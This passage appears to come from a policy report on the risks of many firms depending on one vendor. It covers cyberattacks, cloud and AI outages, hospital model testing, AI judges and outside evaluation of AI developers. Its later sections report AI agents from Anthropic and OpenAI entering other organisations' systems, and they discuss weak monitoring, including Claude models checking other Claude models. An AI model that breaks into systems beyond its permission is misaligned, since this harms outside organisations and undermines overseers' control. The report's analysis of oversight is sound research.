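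The stolen data can't be restored in the same way. Cybersecurity Dive reported after the hearings that the attackers had taken data on a third of Americans. *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems* puts the number at close to 195 million patients, more than half of Americans.

### What the merger contributed

Providers already relied on Change when UnitedHealth bought it in 2022, so an attack that stopped its systems would have interrupted the same payments under any owner.

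Change's weak technology also predated the merger. Witty told Congress that Change was still storing much of its data in physical data centres, which made the data more vulnerable than cloud storage would have, Fierce Healthcare reports. UnitedHealth required multi-factor authentication on systems that outsiders could reach. But 16 months after the purchase, it had not applied that policy to the server the attackers used, and it had not finished upgrading Change's systems.

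UnitedHealth therefore had a chance to close the gap after the merger and missed it. If Change had stayed independent, it might have left the same portal open, and it would probably have had less money to lend to its customers afterwards. The strongest criticism of the merger is that integration made UnitedHealth responsible for old systems before it had made them safe. This criticism rests on one case and doesn't establish that the merger caused the failure.

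*M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (Clement, 2023), a working paper, links American hospital mergers to the data breaches that hospitals had to report to the government between 2010 and 2022. It compares hospitals within a year before or after closing a deal with hospitals whose deals were at least two years away. The probability of a breach was about 3% in the comparison group and 6% around a merger.

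Hacking accounts for most of the increase, rising from 0.52% to 2.6%. Insider breaches, such as lost files or staff looking at records without permission, also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Clement suggests two reasons for the extra hacking. News of the deal may draw attackers before it closes, because a hospital system with enough money for an acquisition may also be able to pay a ransom. After it closes, the two organisations start connecting incompatible systems, which can create new weaknesses. Clement estimates an increase of 1.98 percentage points in the year before closing and 1.62 points in the year after.

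Only the timing distinguishes these explanations. Publicity can continue after a deal closes, and some breaches reported after closing probably happened earlier, so the second estimate may overstate the effect of incompatible systems. The larger increase came before anyone had connected the systems, so better integration would prevent only some of the breaches.

Roll-ups could fare worse than hospitals that merge once. A company that buys several accounting practices a year is always within a year of a deal, so if the hospital pattern carried over, its risk of being hacked would stay higher for as long as it kept buying.

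### An update that crashed hospital computers

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update of its Falcon software to millions of Windows computers at once, crashing them. CrowdStrike could not repair them over the internet, so staff had to fix each one by hand.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on American hospitals using scans of hospitals' internet addresses, which they were already running every few hours to detect ransomware attacks. They also checked the connections through which hospitals exchange patient records. After the CrowdStrike update, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) had a detectable disruption. The record connections failed 128 times on 19 July, up from about 6 times a day in the previous two weeks.

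Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 served patients directly, such as those for fetal monitoring and viewing medical images. Another 631 were either unrelated to care, such as donation pages, or couldn't be identified. The 34% figure therefore overstates how many hospitals had trouble treating patients. But the scans missed computers that can't be reached from the internet, so they may have understated the disruption inside hospitals. Most services recovered within six hours, while about 8% were down for more than 48 hours.

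All the hospitals in the study used Epic's record system, but the faulty software came from CrowdStrike, so a regulator who measured only the concentration of record vendors would have missed this risk. The harm depended on how CrowdStrike released the update as well as on how many customers it had. If it had sent the update to 1% of computers first and waited an hour, most of its customers would probably have been spared.

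### Outages at Amazon and at AI vendors

The cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published an unusually detailed account of its October 2025 outage. The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region, and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports problems at thousands of websites and apps. The messaging service Signal stopped working, and Slack and Zoom had problems.

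As AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains, the fault started in the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely:

1. One copy of this software was running late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one.
2. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date.
3. That left DynamoDB with no addresses in the region, so other systems couldn't find it.
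4. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the system that starts new virtual servers was by then too far behind to catch up. It had to renew contact with a very large number of machines, and its attempts expired before it could finish.

AWS had no established procedure for the last problem. The original fault lasted less than three hours, and its consequences took up most of the remaining time.

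Servers that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their databases in other regions could still use them, although the copies fell out of sync with those in Virginia. Some fallbacks made things worse. AWS's customer-support site moved to another region as planned, but a faulty subsystem then locked out legitimate users. Automatic health checks also removed working equipment from service until engineers turned off the automatic removal.

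Some customers who used AWS outside Virginia also couldn't sign in, because sign-in depended on systems in Virginia. A second region therefore helps only if it can work without the first. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage revived a debate among engineers about using several regions or leaving the public cloud.

AI vendors' outages have been shorter, but on 3 September 2026 several happened at once. Notebookcheck lists an Anthropic incident from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC that affected many Claude models, including the most capable, and an OpenAI incident from 14:58 to 16:55 that affected ChatGPT and Codex. The two overlapped for 78 minutes. SpaceXAI's Grok also had an incident. On Downdetector, a site that collects outage complaints, American users' reports about ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000.

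The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an incident record with an AI-written summary, lists Google's Gemini outage among those that companies confirmed, but Notebookcheck found no official notice from Google and only about 500 user reports. Ticong (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that firms with a second vendor as a fallback had little protection if both vendors were down.

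No shared cause is publicly known, and two outages can overlap by chance. Notebookcheck's figures for downtime over 90 days are roughly 8 and 13 hours. If that downtime came in two-hour outages, one service would have about four and the other about six, which makes 24 possible pairs. Two such outages overlap if they start within two hours of each other, so the chance of an overlap in 90 days (2,160 hours) is about

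24 × 4 ÷ 2,160 ≈ 4%.

If outages were independent, it would not be surprising for two of four services with similar records to be down at the same time about once a year, since four services form six pairs. Three failing at once would be much less likely. But the outages are probably not fully independent, because demand rises everywhere during working hours and users who leave one failing service may overload another.

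Downdetector's data suggest that AI vendors usually fail separately. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* counts the days on which reports about a service exceeded ten times its usual number. The total for four AI apps rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT had 2, so ChatGPT had no disruption of that size on at least 37 of Claude's 39 days. But Claude's use was growing fast, and more users file more reports, so the increase doesn't measure reliability alone.

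If an AI outage starts in one company's data centres, a firm may be able to keep working by using the same model on another host. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers incidents at Microsoft, identifies infrastructure as the main cause of incidents in language-model services.

### When a second vendor would have helped

| Case | Cause | Reach | Recovery | Would a second vendor have helped? |
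|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pymetrics, 2018–2022 | Related models and reused game results | 156 employers | No single repair; game results expired after 330 days | Possibly, if it judged applicants differently |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Stolen login, no second proof of identity | Providers across the United States | 15 days for most pharmacies, over ten weeks for payments | Yes, if the provider was already connected to it |
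| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | Millions of computers; disruptions at 759 hospitals | Mostly within 6 hours, sometimes over 48 | Yes, for computers that ran other security software |
| AWS, 2025 | Error in address software | Thousands of websites and apps | 14.5 hours | Yes, if the backup didn't depend on Virginia |
| AI chatbots, September 2026 | No known shared cause | Users of at least three AI services | About 2 to 3 hours at OpenAI and Anthropic | Only if that vendor was still working |

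The Change Healthcare failure offers the most direct evidence on backups. According to a later account by the American Hospital Association, the effects on hospitals varied with their cash reserves, how much they relied on Change and whether they had more than one vendor. In the March survey, 67% of hospitals found it difficult or very difficult to switch clearinghouses during the crisis, and 81% said their workarounds had been only somewhat successful.

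Competitors took on some of the work, including transactions that UnitedHealth sent them. But a vendor with spare capacity for a few new customers may not be able to serve half the market overnight, so a backup that works for one hospital could fail if every hospital planned to use it.

Keeping a backup may also cost a customer more than it saves. Suppose a standby connection costs a hospital $500,000 a year and would save it $15 million in an attack that happens once in 50 years. The expected saving is $300,000 a year, so the hospital doesn't buy it. If the connection would also save patients and neighbouring clinics $20 million in such an attack, the total expected saving would be $700,000 a year, but the hospital would still have no financial reason to buy it.

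### Failures that a strong vendor prevented

These cases don't show that customers would be safer with small vendors, because incident reports leave out the failures that large vendors prevent. Witty told Congress that UnitedHealth repels more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year. Most might have failed against any competent defence, but some might have succeeded against a small clearinghouse without a security team, and nobody can count how many.

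An invented example shows how news coverage of large failures can mislead. Each of 100 small clearinghouses stops for two weeks once every ten years. Their customers lose an average of 1.4 days a year, in about ten separate incidents. A single large clearinghouse stops for six weeks once every 50 years. Its customers lose only 0.84 days a year, but its one failure leads to congressional hearings and dominates any collection of cases. (As in the earlier arithmetic on joint failures, the single large stoppage may still do more harm if nobody is left to take over the work.)

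Comparing vendors fairly would need continuous records, but Tully and colleagues know of no American organisation that can monitor the availability of the country's health-care technology in near real time. Their own scans covered the two weeks before the CrowdStrike update and the two weeks after it. If such scans ran for several years and recorded each hospital's vendors, researchers could compare the hours lost by customers of large and small vendors and count how many hospitals had outages at the same time.

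## Evidence on oversight when many firms rely on one vendor

A widely used system gives inspectors one thing to examine and its vendor one thing to fix. Suppose 500 hospitals use the same AI model, and each has a 1% chance in any year of noticing a serious fault and publishing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%,

and the vendor can then correct the model for everybody. If each hospital had its own model with its own fault, the hospitals would find about five of the 500 faults in a year, and each discovery would help only one hospital. A public authority with ten inspectors can also examine three vendors far more closely than 500 separate systems.

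The case against concentration is that the 1% may fall when everyone uses the same model. A hospital that expects others to test the model has less reason to test it, and the vendor holds the code, training data and fault reports needed for a thorough test.

A system that many firms share is also harder to stop using. Suppose two of a city's ten accounting practices use tax software that misreads a rule, which costs each practice's clients $300 a day. If the two stop using it, the other eight can take their urgent work, so stopping costs only $200 a day per practice and is worth doing. If all ten use the software, no other practice can take over the urgent work, so stopping costs $1,000 a day per practice, and it is cheaper to keep using the software even though everyone knows it is wrong.

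### How many hospitals test their models

About half of American hospitals use predictive models from their health record vendor, and many don't check them on their own patients. In a 2023 survey that 2,425 hospitals answered, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those hospitals (51% of all hospitals) got models from their record vendor (Nong et al., 2025, *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*). Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

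Hospitals that built their own models tested more often than those that used the vendor's, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Reliance on a vendor may not be the reason, because a hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one. Hospitals with higher profit margins and members of larger hospital systems also tested more. Concentrated hospital ownership may therefore help oversight by giving hospitals access to specialists, even if vendor concentration doesn't.

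The US health department's technology-policy office reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% the year before (ASTP, 2025). Most tested some of their models, but fewer tested all or most of them. Three-quarters said that several groups shared responsibility for evaluation, which could mean careful review or that each group leaves the work to another.

These surveys also cover a shrinking share of the AI that hospitals use. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* describes the rapid spread of tools that draft notes from recorded consultations. These tools are harder to test than risk scores, because a hospital can check a score against what later happened to the patient, while a note has no single correct version. Health record vendors now bundle the tools with their systems, so many hospitals may get them from the same company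 whose simpler models they never tested.

### The sepsis model that one hospital checked

The best-known outside test of a health-record vendor's model partly supports both sides. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had published a critical evaluation, according to *Bending the patient safety curve*.

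In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Of these stays, 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis.

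The model added even less to what doctors already knew. In only 183 of the sepsis cases (7%), it flagged a patient whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

Epic's sepsis model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic's own documents report 76% to 83%. The gap may partly reflect different definitions of when sepsis begins. If Epic's definition depends on when doctors start treatment, a model can do well by detecting that treatment has already started.

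Epic replied that the study was hypothetical and that it left out the adjustment a hospital should make before using the model. It also cited a conference abstract from Prisma Health, a South Carolina hospital group, which linked the model to a 4% fall in deaths among sepsis patients. An abstract is weak evidence, but Epic's point about adjustment was reasonable. Lyons and colleagues (2023) later found that the model's performance varied across nine hospitals in a single network, so it may not perform as poorly elsewhere as it did in Michigan.

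In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own data before use.

One hospital's test therefore did help many others, as proponents of concentration would predict. But the evidence came from a university hospital with its own data scientists, years after hospitals had started using the model. The new version also didn't fix the problem everywhere at once, because every hospital had to retrain it. The hospitals least able to retrain it are probably those that hadn't tested the old version.

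### AI judges prefer models like themselves

Firms that can't afford human testers may ask a second AI model to check the first. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how far such a check can be trusted. They began with a measure of how alike two models are:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

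The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would give the same answer on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 65%

of the questions. If they actually agree on 75%, the similarity is (0.75 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.28. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. The full measure also takes account of how confident each model is in its answers.

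Goel and colleagues had nine models act as judges, marking other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong without seeing the answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because good judges resemble good models, whose answers are more often right. After adjusting for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

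In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The judge therefore overestimated both models' accuracy and ranked them in the wrong order.

An accounting practice that used an AI judge to compare its tax agent with a rival's could get a misleading answer if the judge came from the same vendor as the practice's agent. That agent might win because it and the judge misread the same rules. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* therefore recommends using human reviewers and fixed rules alongside AI judges from different backgrounds.

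Goel and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so choosing a different vendor may help less as models improve. They doubt that question difficulty explains this, because similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. But Jo and colleagues showed with other data that the size of such effects depends on how one defines difficulty.

The experiments have other limits. They measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, and the models are now old. Goel and colleagues also note that they found only correlations, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without making it worse.

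### What evaluators could verify at Anthropic

Having few vendors does make outside evaluation more practical. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. According to Menlo Ventures, three of those companies receive 95% of businesses' API spending. A single evaluator can therefore examine the companies that supply most of the market, but its methods may miss the same problems at all four.

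Vendors' control over what evaluators can see and publish is a harder problem. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.) The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether its evidence supported its conclusions, but they couldn't check that evidence against Anthropic's own records or run new tests.

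Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues had access to the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, but a reader can't tell how that right affects what evaluators choose to write.

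A few days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), promising a team from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. Six evaluators got company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on greater access to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That reason is plausible, and it will apply to any vendor with competitors. When such evidence is redacted, customers have to trust the evaluator instead of the vendor.

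Comparing Anthropic's public and private statements shows why even that is an improvement. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might be higher. The evaluators calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private figures. The public statement was accurate, but it would have led most readers to assume too low a number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

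Preparing evidence for outsiders can also uncover problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of records, which staff found in August while assembling material for outside evaluators. Those records contained a fourth incident.

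The company then scanned 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding them again is reassuring, but it tests the scan only on kinds of incident Anthropic already knew about. The scan also relied on a Claude model to judge the behaviour of other Claude models, an arrangement that Goel and colleagues' results call into question.

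Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's evaluators are an inadequate check because there are too few of them, they have friends at AI companies and share a building with some of those companies' staff, and Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

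The evaluators' critical findings are hard to reconcile with the charge of dependence. In May they had also concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The point about authority is stronger, because evaluators who find a serious fault can publish their conclusion but can't make the vendor stop.

These reviews are also of limited use to downstream firms because they deal with catastrophic risks. A vendor could pass them with a model that regularly misreads the tax code.

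### What public authorities can demand

Most of public authorities' legal powers apply to one company at a time. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned of "the potential for AI-based participants to take increasingly correlated positions" (quoted by the blogger elmerdata in *Algorithmic Monoculture*). The committee was concerned that many traders might use models from the same few vendors, or models of very similar design.

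Suppose ten banks use the same model, and each sells £100 million of a bond when the model predicts trouble. If the market usually trades £5 billion a day, one bank's sale is 2% of a normal day's trading and looks harmless to its supervisor. Together the sales come to 20%, which could push the price down far enough to trigger more selling.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, addressed the problem in its June 2026 annual report. According to elmerdata's summary, the BIS believes supervisors need to see more before they can detect correlated positions, herding or collusion between algorithms. Neither warning gives anyone new powers. The BIS can't inspect banks or vendors, and the committee works mostly through recommendations and other British regulators.

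Two newer sets of rules reach the suppliers themselves, and a third reaches the makers of AI models in any industry:

| Rules | Whom they cover | What authorities can demand | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Technology suppliers that EU authorities name as critical to finance | Information, inspections and reports on how a supplier has followed recommendations; daily penalties for refusing | 19 suppliers named in November 2025 |
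| UK rules on critical third parties | Suppliers that the Treasury names | Information, resilience tests, expert reviews and changes; limits on serving financial firms | Nobody named by January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose AI models sold in the EU | Documents, access to models, corrections and withdrawal; fines | Questions to Anthropic and OpenAI; no fine announced |

Since January 2025, DORA has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. The authorities used these registers to decide which suppliers were critical. The registers come closer than any other source to mapping vendor concentration in a single industry. The first list of critical suppliers includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly makes AI models. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the authorities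 can therefore inspect Amazon more easily than Anthropic.

The EU overseers' recommendations to a supplier aren't binding. If the supplier ignores one, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of the service. That threat is believable against a small supplier but much less so against a cloud company that half of a country's banks depend on.

The law gives Britain's regulators stronger direct powers, including the power to give orders to suppliers, but only over suppliers the Treasury has named. A year after the rules took effect in January 2025, the Treasury had named none, and Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the delay.

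The EU's AI Act covers AI vendors whatever industry they sell to. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a general-purpose model, require corrections, order its maker to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That impact counts towards classing the model as a systemic risk, which gives its maker extra duties.

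The Commission has begun to use these powers cautiously. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, after agents from both companies entered outside systems. Formal investigations are expected as soon as this month, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December relayed by Reuters. No maker has yet had to withdraw a model that thousands of firms rely on, so nobody knows whether the Commission would order a withdrawal.

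Checking each product separately can miss the effect of many firms using the same one, even where the law requires an audit. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit tests whether a tool treats groups differently but doesn't measure how many employers use it, as elmerdata points out. Enforcement has also been weak. The city department in charge received two complaints in two years. It found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 problems among the same companies.

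### Why insurers fear a shared vendor

Insurers have more reason than most regulators to count how many customers rely on each vendor, because they would have to pay all the claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI error. It expects to pay $10 million a year in either of these cases:

- If the errors are independent, $20 million is enough in all but about 0.2% of years. Premiums provide $10 million, so the insurer needs another $10 million in reserve. If its investors want a return of 8% on that money, the reserve adds $800 to each firm's premium of $10,000.
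- If all the firms use one model and fail together, there is a 1% chance of $1 billion in claims. The insurer needs $990 million in reserve, which adds about $79,000 to each premium.

Few firms would pay $89,000 for $1 million of cover against a 1% risk, so the insurer excludes the risk or limits what it will pay. It could cap total payments for any one vendor's failure at $100 million. The extra premium would then be modest, but if a failure hit every firm, each would recover only a tenth of its loss.

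Some insurers have started to exclude AI losses. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to approve policies that exclude AI liabilities, although AIG had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a vendor's mistake that produced 1,000 or 10,000 claims.

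Other insurers do sell AI cover. For example, a 2025 policy from Lloyd's of London insurers and the start-up Armilla pays for some losses when a model performs worse than expected. Insurers exclude AI risks partly because they fear simultaneous claims, but also because they have few past losses from which to set a price and courts have yet to settle who is liable for many AI errors.

An insurer that covers AI losses can demand tests before it sells a policy and charge more to firms that share a vendor. Excluding those losses weakens oversight by removing the insurer's reason to do either, though it also gives firms more reason to check their software because they must bear the losses themselves.

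Cheap insurance could strengthen firms' dependence on AI vendors. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 firms, four AI vendors and several insurers over 300 days, using a language model to make the firms' decisions. With insurance available, 84% of firms ended up using AI, compared with 75% without insurance, and firms stayed with their vendors longer. An average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt with insurance available, compared with 4.3 without it.

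These simulations are weak evidence about real firms. The researchers ran only three pairs, and the rules already tied firms to a vendor until their contracts came up for renewal. Each firm's losses also came from separate tasks, so the simulations don't seem to include the case that worries insurers most, in which one vendor's mistake affects every customer on the same day.

### Requiring a second vendor

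The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to consider concentration risk before they sign a contract and to plan how they would leave a supplier of critical services. It doesn't require a second supplier, though that is the obvious remedy for dependence on one vendor. The Pentagon's eight-month move away from Claude suggests that an organization with an exit plan may still be far from having a working replacement.

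Requiring firms to keep a backup system could be worthwhile where a failure harms people who have no say in the choice of vendor, as when a cyberattack on Change Healthcare delayed patients' care. But much of the cost is fixed. Suppose that connecting, testing and maintaining a second tax system costs an accounting practice $20,000 a year, however many returns it prepares. That is $20 a return for a practice with 1,000 returns and 40 cents for a chain with 50,000. A rule meant to reduce vendor concentration would then give the chain a cost advantage of almost $20 a return, which might persuade some small practices to sell. Exempting small practices would avoid this but leave the firms with the fewest specialists without a backup.

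The backup vendors would also need a lot of spare capacity. If firms' use of AI models matched Menlo Ventures' spending shares and Anthropic's service stopped, OpenAI and Google would have to carry

(55 + 31 + 9) ÷ (31 + 9) ≈ 2.4 times

their usual load from these customers. A regulator would therefore have to check the vendors' capacity as well as the customers' contracts.

A standby system that a firm turns on only during an outage will never reveal the main system's wrong answers. A cheaper arrangement is to run a second model on a small sample all the time. Suppose a practice has 5,000 returns, the main system gets 5% wrong, and the second model checks 100 chosen at random. If the second model never makes the same mistake, the chance that at least one wrong return shows up as a disagreement is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99%. If it repeats 60% of the mistakes at random, the chance is still 87%.

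If both models misinterpret the same new rule, one can repeat all of the other's errors, and the sample will show no disagreement. To catch these errors, the practice needs somebody who has read the rule.
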